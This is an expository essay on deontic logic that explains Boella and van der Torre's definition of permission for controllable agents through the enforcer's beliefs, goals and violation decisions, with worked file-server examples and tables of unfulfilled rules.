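# Defining permission for controllable agents through beliefs, goals and violations

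## What permission means for an agent that can disobey

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. Moral and legal philosophers studied these ideas first, and computer scientists later applied them to systems in which many agents (programs or people that decide for themselves what to do) have to share resources under common rules. Permission is harder to explain than it looks because these agents can break the rules. Telling an agent that it may do something means, at least in part, telling it how someone else will treat the act afterwards. *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) defines permission by what this other party, the agent that enforces the rules, believes and wants.

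The setting is the virtual community, a set of computing sites with different owners that pool their files and machines, as in grid computing or a peer-to-peer network. Running such a community centrally makes little sense, because central administration would interfere with the sites' own business, a local manager can judge an unusual request better than a distant one, and central policies go out of date. The owners also want to keep power over what they own. But the sites form a community only if they share under some common policy.

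Suppose a user, a1, wants a file on a server that a provider, a2, controls. The provider has joined a community under an authority, a3, and the membership terms require a2 to give every member access. But a2 has had bad experiences with a1 and suspects that a1 could damage the server. If a2 denies a1 access, a3 may exclude a2 from the community for a while, but if a2 grants access, the server may go down. The provider then sends a1 the message "you may download this file". What would a2 have to want and do for the message to be true?

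### Permission as the absence of a prohibition

On the oldest formal answer, a2 need not do anything at all. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951 on an analogy with necessity and possibility. A thing is possible when its opposite is not necessary, and in the same way an act is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory. Write p for "a1 downloads the file", ¬p for "a1 does not download the file" and O for "it is obligatory that". Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give the standard definitions of prohibition (F) and permission (P):

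Fp = O¬p (downloading is forbidden: it is obligatory not to download)

Pp = ¬O¬p (downloading is permitted: it is not obligatory not to download)

The usual way to interpret these formulas is to compare the actual situation with its ideal alternatives, the situations in which everything is as it ought to be. Op is true when p holds in all of them, so Pp is true when p holds in at least one, and Fp is true when p holds in none. The logic requires at least one ideal alternative to exist in every case, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, and whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

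By this definition the message is true as long as a2 has no rule against downloading, whether a2 never thought about downloads or considered them and decided to allow them. Von Wright came to think that these two cases were different. In *Norm and Action* (1963), quoted in Hansen and van der Torre's *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (2008), he called an act permitted in the weak sense if it is not forbidden, and permitted in the strong sense if it is not forbidden and some norm also deals with it. He considered only strong permission a kind of norm. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that strong permission requires a code to list explicit permissions as well as obligations.

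It is fair to ask whether that second list does any work. David Lewis described in 1979 a game between a master and a slave, in which the master's commands divide the slave's possible actions into the prohibited and the permissible. Strong permissions are idle here, since whatever the master has not forbidden is allowed already. Eugenio Bulygin, a legal philosopher, extended the game in 1986 by adding a player. A king, Rex, appoints a Minister who can issue commands but cannot alter what Rex has laid down. If Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and the Minister then forbids hunting all week, the ban has no effect on Saturdays. Rex's permission changed nothing on the day he gave it, because nobody had forbidden hunting yet. It took effect only when the Minister overstepped. (Legal theorists more often stress another use of explicit permissions, as exceptions to a prohibition.)

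A strong permission can therefore block a later rule, but a1 still learns little from it about what a2 will do. The user could have a copy of the provider's notice and still be locked out tomorrow, because neither of von Wright's senses of permission connects the notice with what a2 does when it sees the download.

### Preventing a violation or answering it

How much that gap matters depends on how the system deals with forbidden acts. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, explain the two main methods with a train station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before they go onto the platform. The station can use regimentation, which makes the forbidden act impossible, by putting up gates that stop anyone without a ticket. Or it can leave the platform open and fine the people it finds there without tickets. This is called enforcement, because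 the system responds to the forbidden act after it happens instead of preventing it.

Their programming language supports both. In their sample program, a passenger who stands on the platform without a ticket commits a violation and pays ten euros. Being on the train without a ticket carries a special mark, and the language never executes an action whose result would carry that mark, so no passenger can board without a ticket. Passengers can therefore weigh the price of a ticket against the risk of a fine when entering the platform, but not when boarding the train. Enforcement requires the system to observe violations, since it cannot fine a passenger for a violation it does not detect.

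*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) observes that obligations and prohibitions can be written as constraints on what agents do, but that this does not seem to work for permissions, such as the permission to access a resource. If a2's server releases a file only to users a2 has cleared, then "a1 may download" and "a1 can download" are true in exactly the same cases, so "may" adds nothing. If the server is open, a1 can download the file whether or not a2 permits it, and the permission affects what happens to a1 afterwards.

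Boella and van der Torre therefore describe their approach as "not a preventative control system". Users decide whether to respect the provider's policies, and providers decide whether to carry out the community's. Each weighs what it would gain by breaking a norm against what it would lose through the sanction. Their approach is partly forced, because a community cannot compel an independent provider to serve anybody and can only give it a motive to do so.

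Van der Torre still holds this view. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues that designers can write constraints to fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments, and that anywhere else, acting responsibly will sometimes mean breaking a rule. In one of its examples, a robot guide dog disobeys the command to walk on because a car is running the red light. The paper also warns against replacing norms with constraints whenever an activity moves online, where blocking people is easy, because making violations impossible can infringe basic rights.

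Here, a "controllable agent" means one that such a system can govern. It makes its own decisions, but another agent can influence them through the power to count its acts as violations and sanction them. This is a working definition, as Boella and van der Torre do not define the phrase in their 2003 paper. The user a1 is controllable because it depends on a2 for access to the server, and a2 is controllable because it depends on a3 for its membership. No agent has this power over a3. The influence also fails if the agent does not mind the sanction. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless car that always speeds, whose owner wants to show that fines mean nothing to the rich. A fine does not control that agent, though a different sanction might.

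### Treating the enforcer as an agent

In the train-station program, the fine follows the violation automatically, as with a speed camera, but a provider like a2 may miss a violation, or see one and let it pass. In a 2002 article on a game-theoretic approach to norms, Boella and Lesmo held that norms are useless without sanctions, but that a theory may not assume a sanction follows every violation, because somebody has to impose it. They therefore treated a sanction as an action of the normative system, and the system as an agent that decides whether behaviour counts as a violation and so deserves a sanction.

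The term "counts as" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that some rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C" and create facts that would not exist without them. When a piece of paper counts as a five-euro note, its shape is a brute fact, while its status as money is an institutional fact that holds because a community treats it as money. Similarly, "a1 fetched the file at noon" is a brute fact and "a1 committed a violation" is an institutional one. Dastani and colleagues also use counts-as rules, but theirs apply automatically once the brute facts hold. In Boella and van der Torre's account, a2 chooses whether to count the download as a violation and decides separately whether to sanction a1.

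If counting is a choice, a1 has to predict it, which requires a model of a2. The method comes from another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to desire, and expects it to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The method doesn't require the thing to really have beliefs and desires. Boella and van der Torre remark in a later paper, *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, that people describe the behaviour of an affectionate cat this way, and even that of an unwilling screw.

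Agent a1 can take this stance toward the provider, a2, by attributing beliefs, desires and goals to it. For example, a1 might suppose that a2 believes a1 is a member of the community, would prefer not to have to punish anyone (a desire), and sets out to keep its server running (a goal). Agent a1 must also consider how a2 sees a3, because a2 will take into account what a3 may do to it when deciding how to act.

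None of this requires a programmer to have written explicit goals into a2. Boella and van der Torre concede that nobody can prove that an agent has a given goal, and that the only clue is whether it sanctions. The attribution can therefore be tested, but only after the fact, which is too late to help a user decide whether to download.

Taking the stance towards a whole legal system or institution is a bolder step, because it has no body and acts only through its members and representatives. Boella and van der Torre admit that a well-known definition of normative systems, by Jones and Carmo, does not seem to require that such a system have beliefs or goals. They reply that the members of a society hand some of their goals over to the system and rely on it to keep restoring order, so they naturally reason about it as something that pursues those goals. *Attributing mental attitudes to social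 entities* (Boella 2004) extends the comparison by modelling counts-as rules as the system's beliefs and rules that regulate conduct as its goals. The step is smaller with a2, because a2 is a particular agent with a particular server to protect. The 2003 work put several such authorities into one system, each with its own attitudes and some subject to others, and defined permission in the same terms.

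### Whose beliefs and whose goals

Under this definition, a2 permits a1 to do something in a given context if a2 has the goal that, when it believes the context holds, the act does not count as a violation. For example, if the context is that a1 is a member of the community, the message "you may download this file" is true if a2 aims not to count the download as a violation whenever it believes a member made it.

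This permission does not require the provider to welcome the download, and the provider may still wish that a1 would keep away. Nor does the permission by itself commit a2 to sending the file. But it does require more than the provider's silence. A provider that has never considered downloads has no goal about whether to count them as violations, so von Wright's weak permission can hold where this one does not. Boella and van der Torre stress that a permission, as they understand it, is more than the negation of an obligation, because it changes the authority's goals concerning some prohibition.

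Permission also differs from excusing a1 for a violation. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. Their system records a breach of the speed limit, accepts the justification and waives the fine. Under the 2003 definition, a permission to speed in emergencies would apply one step earlier, in the decision about whether there was a violation.

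Whether the permission applies depends on a2's beliefs. Suppose a1 joined the community this morning, but a2 is using yesterday's list of members. Because a2 does not believe that a1 is a member, the goal does not apply, and a2 can treat the download as a violation without going back on its permission. If a2 mistakes an impostor for a member, the impostor benefits from the permission.

The goals also belong to a2, but a1 knows them only through its beliefs about a2. The formal version of the definition therefore states when a1 *believes* that it is permitted to act, so a second mistake is possible. The user may wrongly believe that a2 has a certain goal, download the file in good faith, and learn of the error from the sanction.

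## Describing the agents: what they decide, believe and want

Boella and van der Torre describe each agent with true-or-false statements and if-then rules, and they describe a1's picture of a2 in the same way. Because they use no probabilities or numerical payoffs, they call the method a qualitative game theory. A modeller lists what each agent can decide, then what it believes and wants, and from these can work out what each agent will do.

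### Decisions, parameters and stages

The modeller begins by sorting statements according to who controls them. A *decision variable* is a statement that exactly one agent controls and makes true or false by deciding, such as "a1 downloads the file" for a1 or "a2 locks a1 out" for a2. A *parameter* is a statement about the world all the agents share, and they can influence it only through the effects of their decisions. For example, a1 can decide to download the file, but it cannot decide that the copy it gets will work.

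Each agent decides once, in the fixed order a1, a2, a3. Parameters can change between decisions, so each has a superscript showing when it applies. For a parameter p, p⁰ means that p holds before any agent decides, and p¹ means that p holds after a1's decision. These are different variables, so p⁰ and ¬p¹ can both be true, meaning that p held at first but no longer held after a1's decision.

Each agent pictures the world from just before the previous agent's decision until just after the next agent's, so only a2, in the middle, pictures the whole sequence:

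| Moment | What has just happened | Agents that picture it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has decided yet | a1, a2 |
| 1 | a1 has decided | a1, a2, a3 |
| 2 | a2 has decided | a1, a2, a3 |
| 3 | a3 has decided | a2, a3 |

Boella and van der Torre also require decisions and states to be complete. An agent decides yes or no on each of its decision variables and takes every parameter to be either true or false. This keeps the calculations short, but a2 cannot suspend judgement. The provider in the running case only suspects that a1 could damage the server, so the modeller has to turn that suspicion into a belief that a1 is dangerous or that it is not.

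### From beliefs to expected consequences

An agent uses its *belief rules* to work out what to expect. The rule l₁ ∧ … ∧ lₙ → l means "if l₁ to lₙ all hold, then l holds". Each l is a *literal*, which is a variable or its negation. A rule without conditions starts with ⊤, which is always true.

The operation "out" draws conclusions from the rules. It starts with a set of literals s, adds the conclusion of every rule in the set R whose conditions s already contains, and repeats this until nothing new follows:

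out₀(s, R) = s

outₖ₊₁(s, R) = outₖ(s, R) together with every l for which R has a rule l₁ ∧ … ∧ lₙ → l and l₁, …, lₙ are all in outₖ(s, R)

out(s, R) = everything that appears at some step k

In *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre identify this operation with reusable input/output logic, a known system in which a conclusion can serve as a condition for further rules. Rules apply only from condition to conclusion, so an agent with the rule "if a1 downloads the file, a1 has a copy" does not use the fact that a1 has no copy to conclude that a1 didn't download the file.

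Two rules can disagree, and "out" would then add both a statement and its negation. A second operation, "max", deals with this. It takes the earlier state s, a set f of new facts (a decision or some observations), the rules R, and a priority ordering that ranks sets of rules. It works in five steps:

1. Find every subset of the rules that "out" can apply to s and f without producing a contradiction.
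2. Keep only the subsets that could not take in another rule without producing one.
3. Of these, keep the ones that no other beats in the priority ordering.
4. Apply each remaining subset and collect what follows about the next moment.
5. Carry over from s the value of every parameter that the results of step 4 do not contradict.

Boella and van der Torre illustrate the operation with bare letters. To make the example easier to follow, let a mean "a1 downloads the file", p "the server's copy of the file is damaged" and q "a1 has a working copy".

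Their first example shows how facts persist. At the start, the server's copy of the file is damaged (p⁰) and a1 has a working copy (q⁰). The only rule is a ∧ p⁰ → ¬q¹, which means that downloading a damaged file overwrites the good copy. If a1 downloads, the rule applies without contradiction, because q⁰ and ¬q¹ concern different moments. Step 4 yields a and ¬q¹. In step 5, p carries over because nothing contradicts it, but q does not, because ¬q¹ is already there. In the result, {a, p¹, ¬q¹}, a1 has downloaded the file, the server's copy is still damaged, and a1 no longer has a working copy. Without step 5, the modeller would have to write a rule for everything that a download leaves unchanged.

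In the example about conflicting rules, the server's copy is damaged and a1 has no working copy, so the initial state is {p⁰, ¬q⁰}. a1 has a general rule, a → q¹ (downloading provides a working copy), and an exception, a ∧ p⁰ → ¬q¹ (but not if the server's copy is damaged). Applying both would yield q¹ and ¬q¹, so step 2 leaves two candidates, each containing only one of the rules. If a1 ranks the exception higher, step 3 selects the candidate containing it, and a1 expects {a, p¹, ¬q¹}. If a1 has not ranked the two rules, "max" returns two possible states, one with a working copy and one without, and a1 has to allow for both.

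*What is a Joint Goal?*, an earlier paper from the same circle by Dastani and van der Torre, handled such conflicts by ruling out any decision whose expected consequences contradict each other. Under that theory, a1 in the example could not have downloaded the file, merely because it held a general rule and an exception to it. Dastani and van der Torre listed this treatment of beliefs among several ad hoc choices, and noted that the obvious way of letting belief rules be overridden leads to wishful thinking. The 2003 model lets belief rules be overridden, but it settles conflicts among them with an ordering that ranks only belief rules, so what an agent wants cannot override what it expects.

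### What the authority can observe

After a1 has decided, a2 forms its own view of moment 1, and that view can be wrong. The modeller lists the parameters and decisions of a1 that a2 can observe, and a2 learns the value of everything on the list. It relies on its belief rules for everything else, and assumes that parameters have not changed if no rule covers them.

Suppose the provider, a2, starts from {p⁰, q⁰}, believing that the server's copy is damaged and that a1 has a working one. It has no belief rules. By the time a1 has decided, neither belief is true any more, so a1's state is {¬p¹, ¬q¹}. The provider can inspect its own server but not a1's disk, so it observes ¬p¹ and nothing about q. The "max" operation then gives {¬p¹, q¹}. The provider has corrected its belief about the server but kept an outdated belief about a1's copy, and it will act on both.

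Observations also take precedence over rules, because step 1 discards any set of rules that contradicts them. If a2 has the rule a → q¹ but sees both a download and a missing copy, it drops the rule and keeps both observations.

Boella and van der Torre call this a simple treatment of a complex phenomenon, and it leaves out two kinds of mistake. First, an agent can miss something but cannot observe something false. If a2 takes an impostor for a member, the modeller has to put the error into a2's initial beliefs or its belief rules. Second, because a1 is doing the predicting, a2's expected observations depend on what a1 believes about the world. If a1 wrongly believes that the server's copy is intact, it will predict that a2 will find an intact copy when inspecting the server. The modeller cannot represent the possibility that a2 might discover something a1 does not know.

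### Desires, goals and what remains unfulfilled

*Desire rules* and *goal rules* have the same form as belief rules, but they state what an agent wants or aims at under given conditions. A rule is *unfulfilled* in an outcome if its conditions hold there and its conclusion does not. For example, let r be "a backup of the file exists", and let a1 have the desires p⁰ → q¹ (if the server's copy is damaged at the start, a1 wants a working copy of its own by moment 1) and ⊤ → r² (it wants a backup by moment 2 in any case). If p⁰ and q¹ hold but r² does not, only the desire for a backup is unfulfilled. If the server's copy were intact at the start, the first desire could not be unfulfilled, because its condition would be false.

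Agents choose by what they leave unfulfilled, not by what they fulfil, so it sometimes makes sense to avoid triggering a desire. Dastani and van der Torre give an example in letters, which can be read as a provider that wants to open its server to the public and, if the server is open, wants somebody to watch it. Nobody is available. Opening the server leaves the desire for a watcher unfulfilled, while keeping it closed leaves the desire to open it unfulfilled. A provider that cares more about the watcher keeps the server closed.

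To compare outcomes in general, an agent needs a priority ordering over sets of rules. Boella and van der Torre require only that the ordering be transitive and that a set rank at least as high as any part of it, so that leaving more rules unfulfilled is never better. They do not say where the rest of the ordering comes from, and ten rules make 1,024 sets, too many to rank by hand. Dastani and van der Torre derived the ordering from a ranking of single rules. Their method first removes the rules that two sets have in common. The first set then ranks at least as high as the second if, for every rule left in the second, the first has a rule that ranks higher.

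Suppose a1 cares most about having the file, less about keeping its access to the server, and least about saving bandwidth. If it downloads the file and a2 then locks it out, its desires for access and bandwidth are unfulfilled. If it does not download the file, only its desire for the file is unfulfilled. But a1 still prefers to download the file and lose its access, because under this method no number of lesser desires outweighs a single greater one.

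The 2003 paper uses one type of agent, called "selfish stable". This agent compares two outcomes by their unfulfilled goals first, and by their unfulfilled desires only if the goals are equal. It considers what the authority wants only where the authority's reaction affects the agent's own goals and desires. A respectful agent, by contrast, always tries to fulfil the goals of the normative system. The name "selfish stable" comes from BOID, an agent design that classifies agents by how they settle conflicts between beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires.

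Because agents compare goals before desires, a sanction may fail to deter. Boella and van der Torre define a sanction as something the bearer *desires* to avoid. Suppose having the file is a goal for a1 and keeping its access is only a desire. Then a1 downloads the file however much it dislikes the lockout, because the comparison of goals decides the matter before desires are considered. The threat works only if having the file is also just a desire, or if avoiding the lockout is also a goal. The problem does not arise in any of the paper's worked cases of norms, because a1 has desires and no goals in all of them.

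### Predicting the next agent

Because a2 must take a3's reaction into account, a1 predicts a2's decision by recursive modelling, which includes modelling a2's prediction about a3. For each of its options, a1 works out what a2 will observe and come to believe, how a2 expects a3 to react, and which decision is then best for a2. No agent watches a3, so a3 decides only by its own goals and desires, and the recursion ends there.

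*Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) uses the same chain to explain how an authority can delegate enforcement. The agent in the middle is a "defender", whose duty is to look for violations and sanction them. Ordinary agents predict what the defenders will do, and the defenders predict what the normative system monitoring them will do.

In the file example, a1 knows only its own beliefs and wishes. It has to guess a2's initial beliefs, belief rules, powers of observation, desires, goals and priorities, and then guess the same things for a3 as a2 sees it. The beliefs a1 attributes to a2 can differ from its own. For example, if a1 is a new member and knows that a2's membership list is out of date, it can assume that a2 believes a1 is not a member. But a1 holds only one profile of a2 at a time, so it cannot represent a2 as probably lenient and possibly strict.

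Boella and van der Torre simplify further by assuming that each agent's reaction affects only the agent just before it. The community authority therefore matters to a1 only because a2 takes it into account. This assumption is not always realistic. If a3 expels a2 from the community and the server goes with it, a1 loses its access too. But a1 considers events only up to moment 2, before a3 has decided, so it cannot take this loss into account.

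### Choosing the best decision

One decision *dominates* another if it leads to a better outcome for the agent once later agents have responded optimally. A decision is optimal if no alternative dominates it. The modeller therefore works backwards, finding the last agent's best response to everything that could come before, then the choice of the agent before it, and so on back to a1.

Boella and van der Torre work through a case with two agents in their paper on contracts. A buyer has received goods and decides whether to pay, and an organization then decides whether to impose a penalty. The buyer wants to keep its money and to avoid a penalty. The organization has the goals that buyers pay for shipped goods and that those who do not pay receive a penalty, but it would prefer not to impose penalties. Leaving out the step in which the organization first records a violation, the unfulfilled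 rules are these:

| Buyer | Organization | Unfulfilled for the organization | Unfulfilled for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | does nothing | none | keep the money |
| pays | imposes a penalty | no penalties | keep the money; avoid a penalty |
| does not pay | does nothing | payment; penalty for non-payers | none |
| does not pay | imposes a penalty | payment; no penalties | avoid a penalty |

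If the buyer pays, the organization does best to do nothing. If the buyer does not pay, Boella and van der Torre have to assume that the organization finds a penalty worth its cost, because here they weigh goals and desires together. A selfish stable organization would not need the assumption, since a penalty leaves one goal unfulfilled and inaction leaves two. Either way, the buyer's real choice is between paying and not paying with a penalty, and it pays if it minds the penalty more than the expense. (The printed example ends with the buyer not paying, which contradicts the paper's own principle that agents minimize what they leave unfulfilled.)

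The priority ordering does not have to rank every pair of sets, so two outcomes may not be comparable. Suppose a2 has two goals, one it can fulfil only by locking a1 out and another only by leaving a1 connected, and the modeller has not ranked them. Neither decision dominates the other, so both are optimal for a2, and a1 cannot tell which to expect.

a1's best decision then depends on how the definition is worded. In the 2003 paper, a1 compares whole sequences of its own decision and the responses to it. "Download and stay connected" is better for a1 than "download and lose access", and a2's preferences allow both, so the first eliminates the second. In effect, a1 assumes that when a2's preferences allow several responses, a2 will choose the one a1 prefers. The definition in the contracts paper is more cautious, if one again takes the agent to be minimizing what it leaves unfulfilled. One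 decision beats another only if it turns out better whichever optimal response the authority chooses. For a user that wants the file but fears a lockout more, neither downloading nor abstaining would then beat the other.

The 2003 definition makes less optimistic assumptions about the world than about a2. When a1's unranked belief rules produce several possible states, one decision dominates another only if all of its possible outcomes are better than all of the other decision's possible outcomes. If a download may or may not provide a working copy, and a1 would rather not waste bandwidth on a failure, downloading and not downloading are both optimal.

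Even when all the options are comparable, there may be too many to compare. Dastani and van der Torre warned that a few rules can produce a very large game if the agents have many decision variables. If a1, a2 and a3 each have ten yes-or-no variables, they have 2³⁰ combined decisions, which is more than a billion.

The fixed order of moves does keep the definition of an optimal decision from becoming circular. If agents choose at the same time, each one's best decision depends on the others' best decisions. Dastani and van der Torre therefore used the equilibria of standard game theory, such as the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own decision alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate, and the only equilibrium is that neither does, although both would prefer that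 both did.

When the agents move in turn, the model avoids circular reasoning about each other's decisions, but a1 has no second move. This suits a user who depends on a provider and has nothing to offer in return. In a peer-to-peer network, however, a1 may hold files that a2 wants and could stop sharing them after a lockout. The model leaves out this response, although expecting it might change a2's decision.

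## Writing the prohibition that a permission qualifies

In the 2003 paper, Boella and van der Torre hold that a permission is meaningful only if somebody could forbid the act. Their *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* describes a society that forbids people to enter fenced fields but permits them to enter one close to a river. Somebody who didn't know about the ban would wonder what the permission was for. The ban need not exist yet, since Rex permitted hunting on Saturdays before the Minister forbade it. But to find out what "you may download this file" changes, a modeller must first write down what a2 would do about a download without that message.

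### Violations as decisions

For everything a1 might do or bring about, a2 has a *violation variable*. V1,2(x) means that a2 counts x as a violation by a1. If a2 wants x done, it uses V1,2(¬x), which means that a2 counts the absence of x as a violation. These are decision variables, so the provider, a2, can count a download as a violation, choose not to count it, or accuse a1 of a download that never took place.

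The logician Alan Ross Anderson had already defined x as obligatory if a violation necessarily occurs whenever x fails to hold. Boella and van der Torre name this definition as their inspiration, but they replace Anderson's necessity with a choice by the authority.

### The definition of obligation

Write D2 and G2 for the desire rules and goal rules that a1 attributes to a2. The basic obligation to do x, written O1,2(x), has three clauses:

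1. ⊤ → x is in both D2 and G2.
2. ¬x → V1,2(¬x) is in both D2 and G2.
3. ⊤ → ¬V1,2(¬x) is in D2.

In words, agent a1 believes that agent a2 wants x done and aims at it. Agent a1 also believes that if a2 finds x not done, a2 will want and aim to count this as a violation, and that a2 would prefer there to be no violations.

The fuller version, O1,2(x, s | q), adds a condition q and a sanction s, which is one of a2's decisions. It has six clauses, and their names in the first column are only labels for use below. A prohibition of x is an obligation not to do x, so the modeller writes it by swapping x and ¬x.

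| Name | Whose attitude | Obligation to do x | Prohibition of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| compliance | a2's desire and goal | q → x | q → ¬x |
| recognition | a2's desire and goal | q ∧ ¬x → V1,2(¬x) | q ∧ x → V1,2(x) |
| no accusations | a2's desire | ⊤ → ¬V1,2(¬x) | ⊤ → ¬V1,2(x) |
| punishment | a2's desire and goal | V1,2(¬x) → s | V1,2(x) → s |
| no sanctions | a2's desire | ⊤ → ¬s | ⊤ → ¬s |
| fear of the sanction | a1's desire | ⊤ → ¬s | ⊤ → ¬s |

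Suppose x is "a1 downloads the file", s is "a2 locks a1 out" and q is "the server is overloaded". The prohibition then means that a2 wants and aims for a1 not to download the file while the server is overloaded. If a2 believes that the server is overloaded and that a1 has downloaded the file, a2 wants and aims to count the download as a violation. If a2 counts the download as a violation, it wants and aims to lock a1 out. Other things being equal, a2 would rather not accuse or lock out anybody, and a1 would rather keep its access.

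Boella and van der Torre explain that the rules about a2 are all motivations, not beliefs, because the authority decides whether to recognise and sanction a violation. These rules are also only what a1 attributes to a2, so under the 2003 definition two users can differ about whether they have an obligation. The later paper treats the authority's attitudes as public because all the agents in the system collectively attribute them to it.

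A violation variable does not identify which rule a1 broke, so the wrong punishment can apply when a2 has two bans on the same act. Suppose a2 forbids downloads from an overloaded server, with a one-day lockout as the punishment, and forbids non-members to download at all, with permanent exclusion as the punishment. Both bans use V1,2(x). If a member downloads while the server is overloaded and a2 counts this as a violation, both punishment rules apply, and a2 acquires the goal of permanently excluding the member. The version in the paper on constitutive norms avoids this by repeating the condition in the punishment rule, so that permanent exclusion applies only to non-members.

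### An obligation that a1 keeps out of fear

The first norm that Boella and van der Torre work through, in Example 5 of the 2003 paper, is an obligation that a1 would rather not meet. They state it only in abstract letters, but it can be illustrated with a local policy they mention elsewhere, a ban on storing files of more than 1 GB. Let p mean "a1 has no oversized file on the server", x "a1 deletes its oversized file" and s "a2 locks a1 out". At the start the file is on the server, so p is false. The obligation is O1,2(p¹, s | ⊤), which means that by moment 1 a1 must have no oversized file on the server, whatever the circumstances.

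a1 believes that deleting the file will bring it within the rule (x → p¹). It has no goals and two desires, to keep the file (⊤ → ¬x) and to avoid a lockout (⊤ → ¬s), and it cares more about avoiding the lockout. It expects a2 to observe everything about moment 1, including whether a1 deleted the file. It attributes to a2 the five attitudes in the table above, with p¹ in place of x.

After either choice by a1, a2 has four possible replies, because it decides separately whether to count a violation and whether to lock a1 out. The table lists what each reply leaves unfulfilled. The compliance, recognition and punishment rules are both goals and desires, so the third column covers them as both. The fourth lists only the rules that are desires but not goals.

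| a1's choice | a2's reply | a2's unfulfilled goals | a2's other unfulfilled desires | a1's unfulfilled desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletes the file | does nothing | none | none | keep the file |
| deletes the file | counts a violation and locks a1 out | none | no accusations; no sanctions | keep the file; avoid a lockout |
| deletes the file | counts a violation only | punishment | no accusations | keep the file |
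| deletes the file | locks a1 out only | none | no sanctions | keep the file; avoid a lockout |
| keeps the file | does nothing | compliance; recognition | none | none |
| keeps the file | counts a violation and locks a1 out | compliance | no accusations; no sanctions | avoid a lockout |
| keeps the file | counts a violation only | compliance; punishment | no accusations | none |
| keeps the file | locks a1 out only | compliance; recognition | no sanctions | avoid a lockout |

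If a1 deletes the file, a2 does best to do nothing, which leaves nothing unfulfilled. If a1 keeps the file, a2 cannot fulfil the compliance goal, but counting a violation and locking a1 out leaves no other goal unfulfilled. Each of the other three replies leaves a second goal unfulfilled. The chosen reply goes against a2's desires not to accuse and not to sanction, but a selfish stable agent compares goals before desires. If those desires were goals, they would conflict with the goals of recognition and punishment, and the modeller would have to rank them.

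a1 would most like to keep the file and have a2 do nothing, but it can see that a2 will not reply that way. Its real choice is between losing the file and losing its access. It minds losing its access more, so it deletes the file.

### Removing one clause at a time

The same table shows what each clause contributes. Strike out one rule, look for a2's best reply again, and see what a1 does.

Removing the compliance rule, which Boella and van der Torre call the central clause, changes nobody's behaviour. The rule appears in all four rows where a1 keeps the file, because a2 moves too late to alter what a1 did, so removing it improves each of a2's replies equally. a2 would still lock a1 out for keeping the file, so a1 still deletes it. But a2 no longer aims to get oversized files off its server, and the lockout becomes something like a charge for storing them. A ban with a penalty differs from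 a charge of the same size only in this rule. The difference would matter to a respectful agent, which tries to fulfil the authority's goals, because without the rule the authority has no goal about the file.

Recognition also matters for the selfish a1. Without it, if the provider a2 does nothing about the oversized file, only its goal of compliance is unfulfilled. If a2 counts a violation and locks a1 out, that goal is still unfulfilled and two of a2's desires are frustrated as well. The provider therefore does nothing, a1 keeps the file, and the obligation becomes something a2 wants but does not enforce.

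If the link from violation to sanction is missing, a2 counts the violation but does not lock a1 out, because a lockout would then serve no goal and go against a2's desire not to sanction. Counting the violation is enough to deter an agent that minds a2 considering it a violator. In the example, a1 minds only the lockout, so it keeps the file.

The desire against needless accusations is redundant in the six-clause definition. Even if a2 did not mind accusing people, accusing a compliant a1 would force it either to lock a1 out, which it would rather not do, or to leave the punishment goal unfulfilled, so it would still do best to do nothing. The three-clause definition does need this desire, because there an accusation has no consequences. Without it, a2 would lose nothing by accusing a compliant a1, and both replies would be optimal. As Boella and van der Torre note, the clause requires a2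 to want there to be no violations, which is stronger than having no wish for them.

The desire against needless sanctions gives a2 a reason not to lock out a compliant a1. If a2 lacked this desire, it could lock a1 out without accusing it of anything and leave no rule unfulfilled, so this reply would be as good for a2 as doing nothing. a1 might then delete its file and still lose its access. Under the 2003 definition of an optimal decision, a1 would still comply, because it expects a2 to choose whichever of two equally good replies is better for a1. If a1 prepared for either reply, it would have no clear reason to delete the file.

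Finally, suppose a1 does not mind being without access. The provider replies as before, and a1 keeps the file and suffers nothing it cares about. Oddly, a1 then has no obligation with this sanction, rather than one it ignores, because the definition includes a clause requiring a1 to fear the sanction. It still has the basic three-clause obligation.

### Why an agent breaks the norm

The definition requires a1 to want to avoid the sanction, but not to want this more than whatever the norm costs it. Reverse a1's priorities in the example, so that it would rather lose its access than its file. The provider's best replies stay the same, because they do not depend on how a1 ranks its desires. But a1 now prefers the lockout, so it keeps the file, and a2 counts a violation and locks it out. All six clauses still hold. The obligation exists, a1 violates it and a2 enforces it, and both agents have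 chosen as well as they could. (The commentary in the 2003 paper once calls a1's wish not to do x a goal, although the example lists it as a desire. If it were a goal, the lockout would not deter a1 under either ranking.)

Priorities are only one reason for a violation. Boella and van der Torre (2004), in *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems*, sort these reasons by how complex an agent must be to have them. They begin with the agent's motivations, then add its abilities, its beliefs, and finally the actions it can take to observe its surroundings. The first three kinds of reason are easy to reproduce in Example 5.

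The six clauses do not prevent a2 from demanding something a1 cannot do, so a violation can occur even if a1 fears the lockout most. Suppose the server keeps a backup of the file that a1 cannot remove. The provider will find an oversized file and lock a1 out whether or not a1 deletes its own copy, so a1 may as well keep it.

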